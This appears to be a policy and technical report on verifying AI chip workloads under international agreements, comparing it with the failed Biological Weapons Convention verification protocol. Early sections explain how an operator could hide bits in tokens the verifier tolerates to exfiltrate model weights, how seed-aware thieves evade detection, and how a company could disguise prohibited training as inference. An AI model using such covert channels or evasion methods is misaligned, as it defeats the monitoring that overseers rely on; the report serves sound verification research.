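An operator can use the verifier's tolerance to send secret messages, because a choice between two tokens that the verifier would accept can carry one bit. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies a thief who takes over a server and smuggles out the model's weights in ordinary-looking answers. In the paper's experiments, rounding left about 2% of tokens undetermined. For Qwen3-30B, the check reduced the information the thief could hide to less than 0.5% of what it would be without the check, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

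A company could use the same trick to get the results of undeclared work past a network tap. The example site can process about 50 trillion tokens a month with a model of 100 billion weights. If a tenth of those tokens are answers and 2% of the answer tokens can each carry one hidden bit, the company could send out up to 12.5 GB a month. The weights of another model of that size would take 16 months to send, but a one-megabyte file would take less than four minutes.

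A verifier can look for a pattern of mismatches over many answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, reran honest answers from four models and found mismatches in 0.4–1.75% of tokens. Between 41% and 87% of answers contained at least one, so an alarm at every mismatch would be useless. They instead kept a running score that rises when mismatches are unusually common and accounts for how close the verifier's top two candidates were. If honest traffic stays similar to the calibration traffic, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

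The score detected thieves who didn't know the seed after a median of 6–14 answers, depending on the model. Thieves who knew the seed were harder to detect, because they could choose to deviate only where the top two candidates were nearly tied. In one model, the score detected them when they hid 0.026 bits per token, but in another it missed them at 0.030 bits per token over 250 answers. These weaker results seem more relevant to an agreement, because the operator runs the server and would normally know the seed.

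### Rerunning a model exactly

Cankaya's paper on exact reruns tries to remove the tolerance for rounding differences. Most of these differences recur exactly under the same conditions, so the prover has to record the type of GPU, the exact weights, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes during normal operation, and recording it usually takes one extra number per step.

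In tests on several families of models, reruns under identical conditions matched in every bit, except for some models with weights rounded to integers. The software for those models let the chip add partial results in whatever order they finished, and nobody can record that order without significant overhead.

The verifier doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary CPUs that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips. In one test on part of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) also uses a CPU to reproduce an Nvidia GPU's matrix multiplications exactly, for both training and inference.

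Exact reruns might also expose hidden work. If a company secretly adds a job to a batch, the change in batch size often changes the last digits of the other answers. However, in Cankaya's tests this effect disappeared when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and the average prompt in the usage data cited by the paper is 5,400 tokens long. Some software, including DeepSeek's for its V4 model, is designed to give the same results at every batch size. An agreement that relied on rounding to reveal extra work might have to forbid such software.

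The program also doesn't yet cover training, chips from other manufacturers, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most frontier models. The prover would have to commit to its seeds in advance. Otherwise, it could keep trying seeds until an answer carried the secret message it wanted to send, and the rerun would still match.

### Repeating part of a training run

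In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed a test called proof-of-learning to let developers prove they had trained a model themselves. The developer keeps checkpoints, as in Shavit's scheme, and the verifier reruns some of the segments between them. It accepts a segment if the weights end up close to the recorded ones. The verifier has to allow for some difference because rounding errors build up from one training step to the next.

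Later papers showed how to fabricate records that pass the original test. They mostly covered an impostor who has only the finished model and the data. A company hiding a forbidden run is a stronger opponent, because it knows the true record and might be willing to spend twice the cost of the run on a false one. Shavit wrote in 2023 that existing versions of the test still relied on rules of thumb and were not provably secure.

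Some lies are fairly easy to prevent. A company could claim that a chip's saved weights were just the random numbers that training started from, or report one long run as several short ones. A rule that every run must start from weights generated by a known program from a short seed would expose both. The company could also commit to its data and settings before training, when it can't yet know what weights the chips will save. Committing to data in advance is difficult in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data during training.

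Random sampling is also less effective here. Suppose a record has 1,000 segments and only one is false, because the company has joined the beginning of a permitted run to the end of a forbidden one. Inspectors who choose segments at random would need to rerun 950 for a 95% chance of including the false one. They could start with the most suspicious segments, but the original proof-of-learning test also chose segments by a rule, and the later attacks evaded it.

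Rerunning a segment takes much more computation than checking a chatbot's answer. If a run of 10^25 FLOP has 1,000 equal segments, repeating ten of them takes 10^23 FLOP, which would occupy the whole example site for seven hours. More frequent checkpoints would make the segments shorter, but each checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes. The inspectors also need a cluster that both sides trust, since the company is unlikely to let them take its data and weights away.

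### Proving a result without repeating it

A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of data that convinces a verifier that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing private inputs such as the weights. The verifier needs no sealed room and can often check the proof in well under a second. The method requires a lot of extra computation, nearly all of it done by the prover.

A single A100 running a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. An A100 running at 40% of its peak speed does the pass itself in less than half a second, so the proof takes nearly 2,000 times as long. Karvonen and colleagues quote an estimate of 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens, but that estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. Cankaya assumes that one proof can cover the whole recorded answer, which seems the better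 comparison for a verifier who already has the text.

Sampling makes this overhead look more manageable. Generating 3,000 zkLLM proofs a day would take 28 A100s and give the verifier a 95% chance of catching at least one false record if 0.1% of the records were false. Cankaya expects proofs for a model 100 times larger to take ten times as long, so the same number would need about 280 GPUs. That is still a few per cent of the example site, but the estimate extrapolates far beyond the model sizes tested.

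Other systems are also slow. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) say full proofs take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights, and propose a lighter method based on sampling. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve, the most efficient earlier system, took 71–93 times as long as ordinary prompt reading.

These full proofs usually cover a whole-number version of the model, whose answers can differ from the real model's. Song's system proves a random sample of small blocks from the real floating-point computation and allows each a limited rounding error. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time. At the default settings, a company could skip almost half of the computation and still pass every time. Lowering the share it could skip to a tenth of the computation would take about 6.6 times as much work.

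Song also points out that such a proof shows only that the provider has a correct record of the computation, not which GPU did the work. A company could therefore prove every answer it sent to customers while other chips in the same building trained a forbidden model. To detect that training, a verifier would still need to account for the chips' time, for example with power meters or network taps.

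Proofs for training are less developed. Some earlier systems have to prove every training step separately, and a large run has many thousands of steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this by proving a single forward pass of the finished model, so the work of proving doesn't grow with the length of the run. Its proof took less time than earlier systems need to prove one training step of a much smaller model. But it certifies the outcome of training, whereas enforcing a limit on FLOP requires evidence about the whole run. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang dispute the common view that zero-knowledge proofs are impractical for frontier training, but acknowledge that enforcement of compute thresholds currently relies on developers' self-reports.

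## Does the type of workload reveal its purpose?

An agreement that limits training is meant to prevent certain results of training, such as a model with dangerous new abilities. Companies can get some of the same results through inference, and a lot of training produces nothing the agreement would need to stop. A verifier could therefore correctly label every chip at the example site as training or doing inference and still be wrong about whether the company was keeping the agreement.

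### Reinforcement learning, step by step

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe it as a loop. With maths problems, one round might go like this (the numbers are invented):

1. A program picks 500 problems.
2. The current model writes 16 attempts at each, or 8,000 in total. This is inference, and it uses the same kind of software as a chatbot service.
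3. Another program scores the attempts, giving 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The training software compares each score with the average for that problem.
5. The chips run forward and backward passes over the attempts and update the weights, so that the better attempts become more likely.
6. The new weights go to the chips that write the attempts, and the next round begins.

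In one common method, the comparison in step 4 is

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every attempt gets zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem even though the chips did all the computation needed to generate the attempts.

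Only step 5 includes a backward pass. A second model may score answers that no program can check, but this takes only a forward pass, according to *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025).

Writing the attempts usually takes the most time. It took 65% of training time on average across four algorithms in *SRT* (2026), 64% for a model with 7 billion weights in *EfficientRollout* (2026), and at least 50% for a smaller model in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026). Longer attempts raise the share. *SortedRL* (2026) reports up to 70% of computing resources when an attempt can run to 16,000 tokens. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a maths model with the same limit, and more than 95% with a limit of 32,000 tokens or more. Gholipour and colleagues measured only 49–58% in their own tests, partly because the answers were shorter.

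These are mostly shares of time, and the shares of arithmetic can look very different. By the usual rule of thumb, writing a token takes 2 FLOP per weight and training on it takes 6. If the developer trains on every attempt, writing accounts for only

2 ÷ (2 + 6) = 25%

of the FLOP. If the developer trains on a quarter of the attempts and discards the rest, the share rises to 8 ÷ (8 + 6), or 57%. Writing is slow partly because the chips have to fetch the weights again for every token, and partly because they often have to wait for the longest attempt. In one round that *EfficientRollout* recorded, 99% of the attempts took less than about 30 seconds, but the last one took 123.

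The company could therefore truthfully say that its chips spend most of their time on inference, even if most of their arithmetic is training. It could also generate the attempts at the example site and update the weights somewhere else. All 10,000 chips would then be doing inference, as declared, and a classifier that labelled them "inference" would be correct, even though they were supplying most of the chip-hours for a new model. The regular arrival of new weights would be a clue, and a strict bandwidth limit would slow the deliveries.

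### Writing another model's training data

A developer can also train a model on synthetic data, which is text that another model has generated. In distillation, the developer uses a stronger model's answers to train a weaker one. The chips that generate those answers are running ordinary inference.

Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese AI firms of trying to extract and replicate the abilities of its Claude models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the accused. If the accusation is correct, a verifier at a data centre serving Claude would have seen a declared model answering customers' questions, and rerunning the model on those questions would have confirmed its answers. The training that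 used those answers would have happened on other chips, possibly in another country.

That training can take little compute. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights writes 10 billion tokens of answers. This takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or about eight minutes at the example site's normal working speed. Training a model with 10 billion weights on those answers takes another 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which one server with eight of the site's chips could do in a little over two days. Even the 10^23 FLOP threshold for biological models is more than 100 times the compute used in that training. The smaller model would normally have had earlier training too, but that could have finished long before the agreement began.

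### More ability from the same weights

A model can also solve harder problems without any change to its weights. It can reason for longer before answering, or make many attempts and keep the best one. Suppose it solves a certain problem in 2% of attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

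This takes 100 times as much inference and no training. The gain is smaller if the model tends to repeat the same mistake or if the answers are hard to check.

Changes to the software around a model can also improve its performance. OpenAI reported that two settings raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long records of its work.

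Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models. This is only indirect evidence about the effect of longer reasoning, because developers also give those models extra reinforcement learning. Gholipour and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, improved with more computation during training and when answering.

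### AI research done by agents

Agents are AI models that carry out tasks using tools such as code editors, and they now do part of the work of developing new models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

OpenAI published a second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents' success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% at writing code for running finished models. OpenAI cautioned that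 researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so some of the increase may not be due to better agents.

The median researcher's daily use of agents rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That fits the trend in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

Suppose a million tokens cost $10 on average and the agents run on a model with 100 billion weights. Then $2,400 a day buys each researcher's agents 240 million tokens, which take about 5 × 10^19 FLOP to process. The agents of 1,000 such researchers would occupy the example site for a little over three hours a day, or longer if they mostly wrote text instead of reading it. It would all be inference, and a power meter couldn't distinguish it from the work of a software company whose programmers used the same agents.

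The agents' ideas still need testing, and many of the tests are training runs that a verifier might detect. OpenAI also acknowledges that computing power limits the speed of research. But if the agents found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, a run that would have exceeded the agreed limit could fall well below it.

### Civilian and military inference

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software for finding and choosing targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began in February 2026. Claude provided the system's language features through a platform built by Palantir.

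Maven lets an officer compare the aircraft or other weapons available for a strike by time, distance and fuel. A delivery company might ask Claude which of its vans can reach an address soonest. If a language model made both comparisons, from prompts of the same length, the chips would do essentially the same operations in the same order.

Exactly what Claude did in the war is unclear. According to The Decoder, *The Washington Post* reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. CSIS explains that separate image-recognition models find potential targets in video, while language models appear to converse with analysts and search for patterns across thousands of detections. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted that, as of March, the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using Claude.

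*Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he didn't know what role Claude had played in a strike on a school in Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. He also said the use didn't violate the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision. If the company that built the model doesn't know what it contributed, a verifier with only measurements from the chips would be very unlikely to find out.

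Someone on the other side also used Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company had disrupted over the previous eight months. One involved an Iran-linked account that used Claude to compile "targeting handbooks" and track US naval positions from public information, according to IANS's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026). It is unclear whether Iran used the results in any operation. Anthropic could investigate because it runs the service and can examine an account's activity. A verifier looking only at the type of workload would have seen inference in both cases.

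Maven runs on classified networks, so an inspector might guess its purpose from who controls the hardware rather than from the workload. But that evidence would be missing if a military planner used an ordinary commercial account.

### Training that an agreement may not target

A correct label of "training" can also make harmless work look dangerous. Suppose a weather service trains a forecasting model on decades of temperature and pressure records, using 32 of the example site's chips for a month. The run would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, one three-hundredth of the EU threshold. A ban on all training would prohibit it, even though the finished model can't write a computer virus.

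However, an exemption for scientific models would be risky. Similar models trained on protein sequences might help people design either medicines or toxins. A month of training on 1,000 of the site's chips would use about 10^24 FLOP, which is ten times the 2023 US threshold for biological sequence models and a tenth of the EU's general threshold. The verifier would have to know what kind of data the model was learning from to determine which threshold applied.

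### Can rules use proxies for purpose?

A rule can restrict something easier to observe than purpose. Scher and Thiergart, for example, use the computation in a model's initial training as a proxy for its risk, though they add that later agreements may need to cover inference or further training. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) defends training compute as a proxy for the near term, because a large run needs enough chips and power to be visible and can leave evidence before the model is finished. He doesn't expect the proxy to work permanently, partly because a model can gain abilities by reasoning for longer, without a new training run.

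An agreement could also allow only models on an approved list. A stricter version would register a hash of each approved model's weights, so any altered copy would count as a new model. The table describes the case where the verifier can check each of these proxies reliably.

| Case | Cap on training FLOP | List of approved models | Register of exact weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning split between sites | Catches it if the count covers every site and includes writing the attempts | Misses it if new versions keep the approved name | Catches it after the first update |
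| Writing training data for another model | Catches only a large training run elsewhere | Misses it if the first model is approved | Catches the second model only if a monitored site runs it |
| Longer reasoning | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| AI research by agents | Catches only large training runs that result | Misses it if the agents' model is approved | Misses it if the agents' model is registered |
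| Military planning | Misses it | Misses it if the model is approved | Misses it if the model is registered |
| Training a weather model | Allows a small run, as intended | May block its use until somebody approves it | May block its use until somebody registers it |

The register works best against reinforcement learning because every update changes the model's hash. It would also inconvenience honest developers, who would have to register a new version each time they improved a model. Automatic registration would spare them this work, but it would let a company register every version produced during a prohibited training run.

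A cap that excluded the compute used to write attempts would be easier to calculate, but it would leave out 57% of the FLOP in the example where the developer discards three-quarters of the attempts. Including that compute requires knowing which inference was for training, because the same attempts could pass as answers to customers.

Another weakness of restricting particular models is that the computing may mostly move to other models, as it did at OpenAI in August 2026. After early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber abilities, the company restricted where researchers could run it. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the amount freed, so total use hardly changed. This was one week at one company, and the restrictions may still have made the work safer.

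None of the three proxies detects longer reasoning. A cap on inference could limit it, but the example site uses about 10^25 FLOP a month even if it serves only ordinary customers. A cap low enough to prevent a long effort on one dangerous problem would probably shut down much of that service. Limiting the computation for each request would be less disruptive, but a user could split the problem into many requests.

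Scher and Thiergart suggest building models that refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. A verifier could test such a model, register its weights and then check that the site ran nothing else. This might stop someone who openly asked for help with a prohibited attack, though not someone who disguised the request as a delivery problem.

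Governments may also reject models that refuse some requests. CSIS describes a dispute in which the Pentagon wanted a contract allowing "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic insisted on keeping its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk in response. A government that reacts this way to two restrictions from a domestic company seems unlikely to accept a much longer list in a treaty.

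## Why does the Biological Weapons Convention have no verification protocol?

States have already tried to verify a ban that depends on an activity's purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 outlaws germ weapons but has no inspectors. Its members spent the 1990s negotiating a protocol, or supplementary treaty, to add a verification system, and the talks collapsed in 2001.

### A ban on purposes

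The convention bans its members from making or keeping biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. Lawyers call this wording the general purpose criterion. The convention uses it instead of a list of forbidden microbes, which has the advantage of covering agents nobody has invented yet. But the same flask of anthrax bacteria can therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme.

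A fermenter, a tank in which microbes grow in a warm, nutritious liquid, can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, as Daley points out. An inspector can measure the tank, read the production records and take a sample. If the sample contains anthrax, the owner can say it is for a vaccine, and the inspector then has to judge whether there is more than a vaccine would require.

Inspectors sometimes find obvious grounds for suspicion. James Leonard, a former US disarmament ambassador, told a congressional hearing in July 2001 that UN inspectors in Iraq had found large quantities of material for growing microbes, and that Iraqi officials said somebody had accidentally added a zero to the purchase order (House Committee on Government Reform, *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols*, 2002).

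But a weapons programme doesn't need large quantities. Edward Lacey of the State Department told the same hearing that a useful chemical arsenal takes many tons of agent, while a comparable biological one takes pounds. The equipment fits in a small space inside an ordinary building. Microbes also multiply, so with enough food and room, a gram of bacteria that divide every half hour becomes a kilogram in five hours. A limit on quantity is therefore much less useful for microbes than for uranium.

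### Twenty-one possible measures

In 1991 the convention's members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to look for ways of checking compliance. The group examined 21 measures (Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts, 1993). Twelve were off-site, such as reading scientific publications, collecting trade data and watching from satellites. The other nine were on-site, and included interviewing staff, auditing records, identifying key equipment and taking samples.

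The experts thought satellites were unlikely to detect a violation, because microbiological work has few distinctive signs outside the building. Samples taken outside a site's fence would probably miss anything relevant and could easily give false positives or false negatives. Declarations would provide a useful baseline, but the experts doubted that any country would declare a prohibited activity.

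The experts agreed that no single measure could reliably separate permitted work from prohibited work, but combinations looked more promising. An inspector who compared a site's declaration with its records, equipment and staff interviews might notice inconsistencies. Pearson (1997), in *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits*, drew attention to another idea in the experts' papers, building up a picture of a country's normal biological work over several years so that unusual work would stand out.

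*The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) dismissed the experts' results as vague and inconclusive. The experts did leave many questions open, but they had been told to describe and evaluate measures, not to design a system.

Some governments also ran trial inspections. The Netherlands and Canada held a joint one at a large vaccine plant, and Britain did the same at a small-scale drug production plant. All three governments reported that the visits had not compromised commercial secrets. These were the hosts' own conclusions, and they don't show whether inspectors would have found a hidden weapons programme.

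Later trials involved a wider range of countries. Five Nordic states described one in *Report of a trial random visit to a biopharmaceutical production facility* (1998), and Iran and Switzerland each reported on a trial at a vaccine plant in 1999. The United States held no official trials at its drug companies. Donald Mahley, its chief negotiator, told Congress that publishing the results would have revealed one company's information to its competitors.

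### Six years of negotiation

A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, to draft a legally binding text. The conference asked the group for measures that would cover all relevant facilities and be reliable, cheap and as unintrusive as possible (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). Those aims conflict when a weapons laboratory looks like any other laboratory.

The instructions also gave each bloc something it wanted. According to Ward, Western governments wanted checks on compliance, Russia wanted definitions of the convention's terms, and developing countries wanted help with biotechnology. Every decision needed consensus, so each bloc could hold up the others.

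Russia proposed threshold quantities for dangerous microbes and toxins. A facility that held less than the threshold would be presumed to comply with the convention, whatever its purpose. Ward, who believed that Russia still had a weapons programme, thought these thresholds would create "safe harbors" where a state could do weapons work without fear of challenge.

The group met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001 (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022, *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*). Its last working draft still had more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets around disputed wording. In spring 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, replaced that draft with a compromise called the composite text. This text had three main checks, and Lacey told Congress what he thought was wrong with each.

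| Check | How it would have worked | Lacey's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Every year, members would list biodefence work, high-containment laboratories, work on certain agents and some production plants | They would cover a small fraction of the sites that could make weapons |
| Transparency visits | Inspectors would visit declared sites chosen at random, and each site would decide what they could see | A cheat could clean up first or work at an undeclared site |
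| Challenge investigations | After an allegation, and subject to a vote by members, inspectors could examine a suspect site or a suspicious outbreak of disease | Getting approval and travelling would leave time to hide the evidence |

### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001, Mahley told the group that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. He gave his reasons in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

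The main reason was the number of sites. Mahley said the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, possibly tens of thousands, and that the list kept changing. The protocol would cover an almost random selection of them, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those. If a country with 10,000 capable sites declared 200 and received four visits a year, each declared site would have a 2% chance of a visit in any year. The government could avoid these visits entirely by putting a secret programme at an undeclared site.

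Mahley also argued that visits could harm innocent companies. A plant's capacity can show how large a company expects its market to be, and its equipment layout can show how the company keeps costs down. To protect this information, a company would often have to limit what inspectors saw, and a rival could then claim that it was hiding a weapon.

False accusations were a real possibility. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of attacking it with *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops. Mahley told Congress that rebutting the charge had taken a special meeting of the convention's members and a lot of time.

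Mahley's other objections concerned biodefence, export controls and the US Senate, which would have had to approve the protocol. He thought it very unlikely that the United States would ever join on the terms in the text.

### How much did each reason matter?

The technical difficulty was real, but it doesn't explain the decision by itself. Between 1991 and 2001, the main change was in how useful U.S. administrations thought an imperfect protocol would be. Lacey said three administrations in a row had believed no protocol could make the convention verifiable. The first Bush administration blocked negotiations in 1991 for that reason. The Clinton administration had the same doubts but joined the talks because it thought more openness could still deter violations. The second Bush administration then rejected the result.

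The evidence for the commercial objection is weaker. Revill and colleagues report that the American drug and biotechnology industries feared their secrets would be stolen, and that fear certainly had political weight. But the trials reported to VEREX found no such loss, and the United States had not run its own trials. CSIS (2004) later worked with American industry experts who planned trial inspections. Earlier groups of such experts had disputed the common view that monitoring must expose trade or defence secrets. Mahley himself told Congress that he didn't think drug companies should be exempt.

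Biodefence is harder to judge, because the relevant facts are secret. Mahley said the United States had the most extensive programme of any country in the talks, so it had the most to lose. A full description of a country's defences might show an attacker where they are weak, but a partial one would let a cheating country hide illegal work. Two weeks before Mahley's speech, Leonard had told Congress that nothing in the draft would impair American defences. Mahley said some provisions would, but he didn't name them in his speech.

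Export controls divided the members differently. Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted the protocol to restrict other countries' power to refuse sales of biological equipment. Under their proposal, as Ward describes it, an exporter would have to approve a sale if the buyer's government promised to use the goods peacefully. If the exporter refused, a panel of experts could overrule it, and the exporter might have to reveal secret intelligence to justify its refusal. The proposal would also have abolished the Australia Group, in which mostly Western countries coordinate their export controls.

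The chair's text mostly took the Western side on this, as Mahley acknowledged. The issue therefore seems a weak reason for the United States to reject the text, but it gave other countries a good reason to. In May 2001 China, Iran, Pakistan and four other countries called for a return to the old bracketed draft. Ward argues that the talks would have failed even if the United States had stayed in.

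That is plausible but impossible to test. On the day Mahley spoke, India's ambassador said he was confident that the group would conclude a protocol (Sood, 2001), though diplomats often express such confidence. Technology seems to have limited what the protocol could achieve, and politics made several governments unwilling to accept much of a burden for so little benefit. The group needed consensus, so any one of these governments could have blocked it.

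### Deterrence without proof

The protocol's defenders mostly accepted that it couldn't prove compliance. Leonard told Congress that even an intrusive version would not give high confidence of catching a violator. He supported it anyway because violators still couldn't be sure they would escape detection. Somebody might defect with documents or samples, or a clean-up might leave traces, as some clean-ups had in Iraq. He also thought potential violators tended to overestimate what American intelligence could detect.

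Leonard expected that a government planning a weapons programme would probably stay out of the protocol rather than join and try to evade it, so its absence would be informative. He called the existing convention, which has no verification, "a kind of open invitation" to build biological weapons.

*The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the American decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". The two sides were partly judging the draft protocol by different standards. Lacey asked if inspections could establish whether a country was complying, while Leonard asked if they would make cheating riskier. By Leonard's standard, the protocol probably had some value, since the alternative was no inspections. Nobody could say how much, and it might not have worried a state with good security and an undeclared building.

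### Why chemical plants have routine inspections

Leonard also objected to the idea that a ban on purposes can't be verified. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also has a general purpose criterion, and inspectors routinely visit chemical plants. Its negotiators used the broad ban to define what is illegal and added lists of chemicals, called schedules, to determine where inspectors look.

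Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains chemical weapons and closely related chemicals with few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 chemicals have some industrial uses, and factories make Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. Pearson's summary lists the amounts at which the main duties begin.

| Type of chemical | Example | Site must declare it from | Inspections possible from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, ricin | 100 g | 100 g |
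| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 30 or 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a site that makes 20 tonnes of phosgene a year doesn't have to declare it, but using any of it as a weapon is still illegal. The thresholds Russia wanted for biology, by contrast, would have made small amounts presumptively legal. The chemical ban also covers new weapons because it depends on purpose. It applied to the Novichok nerve agent that poisoned Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, which was on none of the convention's schedules at the time.

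The Government of Canada describes a routine inspection in which the team has only 24 hours to check maps and the previous year's production records, assess the plant's engineering, and visit the quality-control laboratory and the first-aid room. Inspectors presumably visit the first-aid room because its supplies reflect what the workers handle.

In the late 2010s, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the verification system for chemical weapons, carried out 241 industrial inspections a year. About 5,000 sites were subject to inspection, so the average site could expect a visit roughly once every 20 years, though inspectors visited riskier types of site more often.

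The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections of any site that a member suspects. To protect secrets, the site can use managed access, which means limiting what inspectors see while offering another way to answer their question. Staff can cover equipment, put away documents and log off computers. They can also limit sample tests to checking for listed chemicals, so that inspectors don't learn what else is in the sample. The draft biological protocol included managed access too, but Lacey feared that a cheat would use it to withhold the evidence that mattered.

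Mahley explained well why the system for verifying chemical weapons bans doesn't transfer easily to biology. Cost confines production of the most relevant chemicals to a limited number of plants, which need recognisable equipment because the chemicals are toxic and corrosive. Inspectors can therefore make a fairly complete list of these plants, and a plant missing from it is suspicious in itself. But almost any biological facility of reasonable size could do weapons work, so a laboratory missing from such a list proves very little.

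The chemical and biotechnology industries also responded differently to inspections. Revill and colleagues quote Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector, who thought chemical companies accepted inspections partly out of "historical guilt" over their role in chemical warfare. Biotechnology companies felt no such guilt and never accepted intrusive inspections.

### The convention since 2001

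The American rejection ended the talks but not the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, so the group still formally exists. Mahley had told Congress that he knew of no legal basis for the mandate to expire, and many developing countries have kept asking to resume negotiations. In 2022 the convention had a support staff of three.

Members did agree that year to set up a new working group on strengthening the convention. Compliance and verification is one of its seven topics, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (October 2025) notes that creating the new group did not affect the old one's mandate.

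In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. AI could help with some of the 21 measures from 1993. The experts worried then about the cost of translating foreign publications and the volume of trade data, and language models have made both problems much smaller. But software that reads documents won't find weapons work that a laboratory keeps out of them. In August 2026, Daley noted that the convention still had no standing international verification system.

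### Which of these problems do AI chips share?

Large AI clusters are much easier to find than biological weapons. El Capitan draws about 780 watts per accelerator. At that rate, the example site's 10,000 chips would need nearly 8 megawatts, plus cooling. Daley adds that clusters depend on a concentrated supply chain for their chips. A verifier could therefore hope to list nearly all large sites, which nobody could do for fermenters. Unlike pathogens, chips also don't multiply, so a state that hides 100 of them still has 100 a month later.

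In these respects, chips are more like the scheduled chemicals than like microbes. An agreement could copy the chemical system by requiring owners to declare clusters above one size and accept inspections of those above a larger size. It could also ban certain uses on clusters of any size, including those too small for routine checks.

Verifying AI computation becomes more like verifying a ban on biological weapons as the dangerous computation gets smaller. The eight-chip server that could train a model on another model's answers in two days would draw about 6 kilowatts, roughly as much as two or three electric kettles, and would fit in a cupboard. If training runs of that size became dangerous, a verifier would face something close to Mahley's problem of tens of thousands of ordinary buildings.

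Verifying what chips do inside a declared site looks more like verifying biological work. Vaynman and Volpe consider the military and civilian uses of both AI and biotechnology hard to tell apart, and both technologies widely integrated across the two sectors. A fermenter may keep traces of its last job that an inspector could swab, but a chip keeps no such residue. However, a network tap could record a chip's work as it happened, and the biological negotiators had no equivalent for fermenters.

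Classified clusters would pose the same problem as biodefence laboratories, because a state would want to exempt the sites that other states most wanted to inspect.

The dispute over export controls could also return in negotiations over AI. In the biological talks, several countries would accept inspections only in return for freer trade, and Mahley said the United States would never agree to that. China could similarly ask for access to advanced American chips in return for opening its data centres to inspection.

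## What secrets would workload verification expose?

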